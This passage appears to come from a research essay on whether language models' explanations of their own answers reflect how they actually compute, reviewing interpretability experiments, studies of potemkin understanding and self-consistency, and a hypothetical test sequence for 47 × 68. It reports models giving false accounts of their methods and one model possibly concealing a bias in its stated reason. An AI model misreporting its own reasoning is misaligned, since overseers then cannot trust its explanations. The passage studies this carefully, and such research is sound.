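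On this reading, Haiku's rough estimate and final digit could be pieces of a large circle and a small one. Goodfire suspects large circles are imprecise and small ones help separate neighbouring numbers. As this would predict, when Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons in Llama that track whether a sum is odd or even, the model shifted probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. But none of these studies looked for circles in Haiku, and finding them would not settle how it adds. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models with similar representations of numbers can use them in fundamentally different ways. In models trained on addition from scratch, whether the circles appear depends on how the software splits numbers into tokens.

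The dispute has limited bearing on Haiku's explanation of its own addition, because helices, heuristics and Haiku's two pathways all work without the schoolbook carry. But *Addition in Four Movements* cites studies that found components that handle carries in models with about 7 billion weights. If one of those models said it had carried the 1, it might be partly right. To find out, researchers have to check the particular model, and preferably the particular sum.

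### Three kinds of evidence that failed their controls

When a model's explanation of its own answer leaves out the cause, the forward passes that wrote the explanation may have had no access to that cause, or they may have used it without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tried to tell these two cases apart by looking inside four small open models.

To be sure what caused the models' answers, Eftekharizadeh began each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. In the three main models, this cue raised the share of answers naming X by 64 to 68 percentage points, from a baseline of about 22%. The model then had to complete the sentence "Why did you choose (X)? Because". A program searched the explanations for mentions of the expert, and Eftekharizadeh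 checked the results for false alarms and misses.

| Model | Rise in the cued answer, in points | Explanations that mention the cue | Result of the main internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75% | No measurable effect |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43% | Clear effect, mostly reproduced by a control |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43% | Negligible effect |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | 1.37% | Passed on one measure, with unequal edits |

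Qwen3-8B mentioned the cue more often largely because its answers sometimes disagreed with the cue. Its explanations named the expert in 16.7% of cases where it did not follow the cue, but in only 3.1% of cases where it did.

Eftekharizadeh first looked for a small set of components that caused the cue's effect on the explanation. On one group of questions, the top components had 2.42 times the effect of randomly chosen ones of the same type. On an independent group, the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2, and the effect was too small compared with its spread. A component can score well on this test because it matters for writing fluent text of any kind.

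Another test patched activations from the pass that chose the answer into the pass that began the explanation, which shifted the explanation's next-word probabilities by 0.194. Activations from a run in which the expert had named a different wrong option shifted them by 0.189, so almost none of the shift depended on which option the cue named. Part of the original effect came from a misalignment between the positions of the two texts. After Eftekharizadeh corrected this, the difference between the two sources of activations was −0.0017, which is indistinguishable from zero.

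The main test looked for a direction in the activations that represented the option named by the cue. It found one easily. On questions kept out of the fitting, the fitted directions accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation that came from changing the cue. Eftekharizadeh then erased this direction at the position where the model gives its answer, or replaced its value with the one from a run with a different cue, and measured the effect on the first word of the explanation:

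Δ = Σ (p\* − p) · u / Σ (p′ − p) · u, where u = log p′ − log p

The sums run over all possible next tokens. A token has probability p in the normal run, p\* after the intervention, and p′ when the cue is changed to name the other option. A Δ of 0 means the intervention did not shift the probabilities toward those the other cue produces, and a Δ of 1 means it shifted them as far as changing the cue does.

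Erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B gave a Δ of 0.0028, the largest effect in the study. The effect was small but statistically clear, and it was larger than the effect of erasing random directions with the same typical geometry as the model's activations. Many researchers would have concluded, without further tests, that the explanation uses the cue.

Eftekharizadeh also ran a scrambled-label control. For each question used in the fitting, the control shuffled the labels recording which option the cue had named, and then fitted a direction by the same procedure. The new direction could no longer represent the cue's choice, so any effect it had must have come from something else, such as the fitting procedure or the general sensitivity of that part of the network. Its average Δ was 0.0019, about 70% of the original effect, with edits of about the same size. The criterion set in advance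 required the control's share to be reliably below 50%, so the original result failed this test, although it had passed the comparison with random directions. The control isn't perfect, because shuffling also changes which pairs of options the fitting compares.

Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh tested after the other three, passed. Replacing the direction gave a Δ of 0.00047, and neither control produced even half that effect in any of three repetitions. But the real edits were about three times as large as the scrambled ones and about twelve times as large as the random ones, so their size might explain the larger effect. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain, and the model may have responded to that. When Eftekharizadeh erased the direction instead, the edits were of similar size and the effect disappeared. Eftekharizadeh still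 recorded the result as a pass, because changing the rule afterwards would have defeated the rule's purpose.

### "Not established" does not mean "absent"

Eftekharizadeh concludes that the three main models' access to the cue when they explained themselves is "not established", which does not mean they had no access. The main test changed one direction, in one layer, at one position in the text. The explanation might draw on the cue through several positions at once, through attention patterns, or in a form that no single direction captures. The expert's sentence also stayed in the prompt, where the later passes could read it directly.

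The choice of layer makes a missed route more likely. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to read, which was layer 2 or 3, close to the words of the cue. Information may be easy to read in one layer but affect the model's output in another. Choosing the layer where the intervention had the most effect would have been worse, because searching through enough layers will produce a favourable result by chance.

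A failed control lowers confidence in the claim it tested, so Llama-3.2-3B's 0.0028 is now poor evidence that explanations use the cue. It provides little evidence about routes that nobody tested. Lindsey and colleagues are similarly cautious about safety audits. If they found no dangerous reasoning in their graphs of a model, they would count this as only modest evidence that there was none.

Another limit of the design is that the model always had to explain answer X, even when it had resisted the cue and would have chosen something else, so some explanations justified a choice it had not made. The study doesn't show that models generally explain themselves without consulting the causes of their answers. Its more useful result is that finding information inside a model, and even changing the model's behaviour by editing that information, does not show that the model uses it as the researcher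 supposes. Singh and colleagues make a related point about reports of injected concepts.

### The researcher's access is not the model's

These experiments give researchers an advantage that psychologists lack, but they give the model no new knowledge of itself. Software copies the activations out of the network for researchers to study. When the model writes an explanation, it has only the text and the cache of its earlier computation, not the researcher's graph. Similarly, a neurologist's scan of a patient's brain doesn't teach the patient how she reads mirror writing. If a researcher pastes the graph into the conversation, the model can describe it, but so could any other model given the same text.

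Looking inside a model reduces the need for the analogy with human memory. Psychologists inferred two memory systems partly because they couldn't observe either one directly. Lindsey and colleagues could compare Haiku's account with its circuit without any theory of memory, and Feucht and colleagues could show that many of Llama's errors arose after it had done the addition but before it gave the month. In such cases, calling the mechanism "procedural memory" adds little to its description.

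But none of this refutes the analogy, because the same tools could produce evidence for it. A good place to start would be Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons. Llama adds badly without them, and researchers could test whether it still explains correctly how to add. They would have to ask for the rule alone, because working through an example would require the missing neurons. If Llama could still explain the rule, supporters of the analogy would have half of a double dissociation.

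## When the human comparison helps researchers and when it misleads them

Some conclusions that researchers draw from the comparison with human memory are sound even if a model has nothing like separate memories for facts and skills. These are mostly advice about how to test a model. The misleading conclusions are claims about what is inside it.

| What the comparison suggests | Is it sound for language models? |
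|---|---|
| A fluent explanation does not prove skill | Yes |
| Researchers should test explaining and doing separately | Yes |
| Controls from research on human self-report also work for models | Yes, with some changes |
| A second store holds the true method | No, nobody has found one |
| Training cannot make some skills reportable | No, training has already improved some reports |
| A hidden "doer" knows the method, but the "speaker" cannot reach it | No |
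| A false explanation is a lie | Not without further evidence |

### A correct definition is weak evidence of skill

A teacher who hears a student define a haiku correctly usually assumes that the student can recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain what justifies this assumption and argue that tests made for people work on models only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do.

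Let X be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation f labels each string valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct interpretation. People hold only a few of the possible wrong interpretations. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions S a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might hold:

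f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S ⇒ f = f\*

A person who correctly answers all the questions in a concept's keystone set must understand the concept. But a model might interpret the concept in a way no person would, answer all of those questions correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were only facades.

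"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" uses definitions as a test because a person who can define a concept correctly is expected to understand it. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to classify examples of the concepts, produce new examples under set conditions, and edit examples so that they did or did not qualify. On concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks, and misclassified about 28% of the examples. The paper reports the classification rate as 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that 1 would mean guessing. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that broke it, and then correctly judged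 that the line didn't rhyme.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply and that the study has no human baseline. The objection is fair. Ryle's chess player recites every maxim and still plays stupidly, so when a concept is hard to apply, defining it correctly probably doesn't show that a person understands it either. The reply also halves all three reported rates to undo the doubling, but Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the classification rate, so its figure of 20% for production and editing is too low.

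The framework also counts slips as misunderstanding. Someone who understands haikus but once miscounts a syllable has an f that differs from f\*. In a further analysis, the researchers required models to classify some examples correctly as well as define the concept, and the models did only modestly better on later examples. If the models had understood some concepts and not others, the extra questions should have identified the ones they understood. The small gain suggests that errors were scattered across most concepts, as slips would be.

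These doubts are about what the failures mean. With these models, inferring skill from a good definition was still wrong too often to be useful.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, agree with themselves. Each model produced something with a stated property, such as an example of a concept, and then judged whether its output had that property. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average scores on six tests about examples and attributes ranged from 0.60 to 0.91. In one inconsistent case, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch and then rejected its own list.

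Models that were more self-consistent also repeated more medical mistakes from a list that physicians had confirmed, even after the researchers allowed for their scores on medical exam questions. This association holds only between models, so it depends on a small number of them. Within a single model, the concepts it applied most consistently were not the ones on which it made the most mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that a model that tends to say yes will be self-consistent. Even so, researchers can't treat a match between what a model says and what it does as a sign that either is correct.

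In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people tried to predict a model's next answer before and after reading its explanation. The explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model also applied, but persuasive explanations without such a criterion could distract people.

### Testing the parts separately

Researchers who expect a model's ability to explain a task to differ from its ability to do it will test each separately, whatever they believe about memory. In an early example, *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 split worked solutions into facts and a general plan, gave models one or the other as a hint, and measured how much each reduced errors. Facts helped more on 10 of 13 datasets, and the plan helped more on the other three, which were two sets of elementary arithmetic problems and one of common-sense questions.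 Both hints were text in the prompt, so the experiment shows which kind of information a model was missing but not where it stores either kind.

Judging an explanation is another distinct task. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that every model tested accepted the same 69 faulty definitions, 62 of which had a part missing. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted a definition that left out when a computer loads pages into main memory, although its own reasoning included the missing condition, which shows that it had the relevant knowledge.

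### Dismissing a skill because it is unlike ours

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024; published in *Computational Linguistics*, March 2026), Millière and Rathkopf warn against concluding too much from failures like this one. They distinguish performance, which is how closely behaviour meets a standard, from competence, which is the computational capacity to meet it under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of anxiety. They complain that researchers use this distinction almost only to question models' successes, and take their failures at face value.

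"Auxiliary oversight" is the mistake of assuming that failure always shows a lack of competence, when it can have other causes. In one comparison, people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When a later researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. A model may also need more computation than the test allows. One experimental model, which refines its internal state repeatedly before it answers, first completed a sentence about home-made lamps with "jars", then correctly chose "glow sticks" after more rounds. Mechanisms within a model can also interfere with one another. Small transformers had already learned a general method for modular addition while memorised answers were still causing errors on new sums.

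Millière and Rathkopf also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing a model's method because people don't use it. They grant that a giant table of memorised sums would not be competence at addition, because it fails on any new sum, but a general algorithm would be, however odd it looks to us. By this standard, Haiku's method of combining a rough estimate with a final digit is competence to the extent that it generalises, and Haiku's false account of carrying the 1 doesn't count against it.

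Beckmann and Queloz describe a clearer case, a network that adds numbers modulo 113 by treating them as angles. For 55 + 71, the correct answer is 13. A wave that completes one cycle over the 113 numbers peaks at 13, but it is so flat there that neighbouring answers score almost as well. Faster waves have sharper peaks, but they also peak at wrong answers. The network combines several waves, which reinforce one another at 13. Beckmann and Queloz count this as a sign of understanding, because one circuit replaces many memorised cases and works on every input.

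Millière and Rathkopf argue that human cognition is a good place to start when studying models but shouldn't be a requirement, and that researchers should revise their categories as they learn how models work. They are answering the objection that human cognition might be the only proper yardstick, since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. Their advice also applies to procedural memory, which can suggest what to look for in a model, though a model can have a skill without it.

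Later writers differ about which mistake is the greater danger. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns against both, and links Millière and Rathkopf's concern to what the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial". Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, share Mancoridis and colleagues' suspicion of tests made for people but want researchers to give up more, arguing that borrowed human assumptions, such as the idea that models must reason in natural language, narrow what researchers try. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) counts models' failures as evidence against "robust moral competence", which looks like the inference Millière and Rathkopf criticise. But the word "robust" matters, because a failure caused by awkward wording does show that an ability is fragile, though it may not show that the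 ability is missing.

Mancoridis and colleagues' results allow a partial test of whether auxiliary factors explain the failures. If the models failed only because they lacked room to compute, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, should do better than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. R1 did classify better (0.47 against 0.57 on the doubled scale, where lower is better), but it was no better at producing examples (0.39 against 0.38) and worse at editing them (0.52 against 0.36). So too little computation can't be the whole explanation. Nobody has ruled out other factors. For example, models read tokens and don't hear rhymes.

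### Controls borrowed from psychology

The controls psychologists use to decide when to believe people's accounts of themselves also work well on language models. The one most often used on models is Nisbett and Wilson's, which compares a person's account with an outsider's. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) had models read a record of their own past behaviour and predict how they would behave in new tests. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records reached 0.28. The useful information was in the record, and the models had no advantage in predicting themselves.

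Another control comes from choice blindness experiments, in which a researcher secretly swaps the option a person chose for one they rejected. Many people then explain why they prefer the rejected option. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapted this design to 15 models. Each model chose between two responses, and the researchers then calmly thanked it for choosing the other one. In a separate condition, they described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider. Comparing the two conditions can distinguish a model that misses the swap from one that gives in to pressure. The human design needs some adjustment, because each model's original choice stayed in the conversation, where the model could attend to it.

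Singh and colleagues add a lesson from research on animals. Some animals behaved as if they monitored their own uncertainty, but critics could explain the behaviour without self-monitoring. The dispute moved forward only when researchers had neural as well as behavioural evidence, and Singh and colleagues want both for models.

### Where the comparison misleads

A language model can add without any part of its network containing a description of how it adds, just as a pocket calculator contains no account of how it multiplies. In people, skills they can't describe seem to depend on a different system from the one for facts, so the human comparison can mislead researchers into thinking that a model's true method sits in a second store and that its explanation came from the wrong one.

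Training has already improved models' reports of what their answers depend on, so researchers can't conclude from the human comparison that some skills must stay beyond report, as the amnesic patients' learned choices did. They also can't assume that training will succeed. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations as well as to answer yes-or-no questions about edits to a prompt. A model with 397 billion weights became more accurate at naming a planted hint as the cause of its answer, improving from 0.59 to 0.68, but one with 8 billion did not improve. On other behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak models predict what the explaining model would do, but they misled strong models because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

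Describing a language model as a silent "doer" and a "speaker" who can't reach it treats each half of the model as a small person. The same weights calculate and explain, and no part of them has to hold a finished explanation. If one existed, we might expect tools that read activations to find it. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three such tools and asked it to predict whether an edit would change another model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. One tool describes activations in words, and its descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour. But they stated that the cause led to the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. Better tools might find more, or the link may exist only in the weights. In either case, the comparison encourages researchers to try to reconnect the speaker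 to the doer, when training the model on true explanations may be enough.

We expect people to know what they did a moment ago, so a person who gives a false account of how they just did a sum can seem to be lying. A model that gives a false account is lying only if it represents the true method and states another one in order to mislead. *Position* (2026) notes that the same behaviour can come from ambiguous instructions, role-play, habits that training rewarded or a genuine goal.

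In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it contradicted that explanation by swerving into the men. Across the study's income questions, changing a person's sex, race or age did not make misleading explanations more likely, while changing their education or occupation did. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting complicated reasons into words. A model could still conceal a particular bias, as GPT-5.2 may have done here, but showing that would take evidence that it states the true reason when it has no motive to hide it.

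### A worked example: 47 × 68

Suppose an open model answers 47 × 68 with 3196 and writes no working. Asked how, it says it multiplied 47 by 8 to get 376, multiplied 47 by 60 to get 2820, and added the two. This is a correct way to multiply, but the model may not have used it. Four checks can help show whether it did. The checks that take the least work come first, and training comes last because it may change how the model multiplies as well as what it reports. Nobody has published this series of checks for multiplication, and the results and numbers given for it here are hypothetical.

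Researchers begin by asking another model how the first one probably got its answer. Matching words prove little, because almost anyone would give the schoolbook account. It is better to test whether the explanation helps an observer predict which other products the model will get wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* provides a suitable score:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

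If the observer is right 60% of the time without an explanation, 72% with the model's own and 71% with the outsider's, the explanations reduce the observer's errors by 30% and 27.5%, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. The real study found average advantages of 1.7 to 4.3 points for models' own explanations. Similarity between models might account for differences of this size, so the outsiders should include a closely related model.

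Next, the researchers open a new conversation and ask the model how it multiplies two-digit numbers without writing anything down. The model has the same weights but none of the activations from computing 47 × 68.

For the third check, researchers look for 376 and 2820 in the activations behind the answer. If replacing 376 with 476 changes the answer to 3296, the model was using that product, and its explanation was at least partly true. They can't just ask it to explain again, because a model that sees 3296 in the conversation could subtract 2820 to get 476. So they change both products, to 476 and 2720, which keeps the answer at 3196 and the text identical. They then remove the changes and ask the model how it got the answer. If it mentions 476 much more often than after matched control edits, it must have got the number from the stored results of the earlier pass. If they find no such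 products, and the model instead combines an estimate near 3200 with a final digit of 6, the explanation was false. They can then alter the estimate and see whether the explanation changes.

Finally, they use interventions on many products to establish what the model does, train it on true descriptions of this, and test it on products they kept out of training. They also train an outsider on the same descriptions. Published results are mixed on whether the model will do better than the outsider. Karvonen and colleagues' outsiders did as well as the model itself, but in one of Guo and colleagues' experiments a model explained its current behaviour better than a second model trained to explain that behaviour. The researchers should also repeat the third check after training, because the model may have started multiplying the way it learned to describe.

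| Check | Hypothetical result | Account it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Ask another model | The outsider's explanation predicts errors as well as the model's own | Training signals: the model gave the usual human explanation |
| | The model's own explanation predicts far better, even compared with a close relative's | The third view: the model can report some of its processing |
| Ask in a new conversation | The model gives the same schoolbook account | Training signals: the account didn't need this calculation |
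| | The model gives a correct account only in the original conversation | The third view: later passes read stored results |
| | The model says that it can't tell how it multiplies | The analogy, weakly: amnesic patients also could not say, but training can teach a model to disclaim |
| Change an internal step and ask again | The calculation changes but the explanation does not | Training signals |
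| | The explanation mentions the altered number | The third view |
| Train on verified reports | The model improves, and so does the outsider, by as much | Training signals: both learned facts about the model from the examples |
| | The model improves much more than the outsider | The third view: training taught it to use information it could already reach |
| | Reports on multiplication don't improve, though the same training works for other tasks | The analogy, or a calculation that is entirely automatic |

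The last result would most encourage supporters of the analogy, but it would not distinguish their account from the third view. To do that, they would need a double dissociation between multiplying and explaining.
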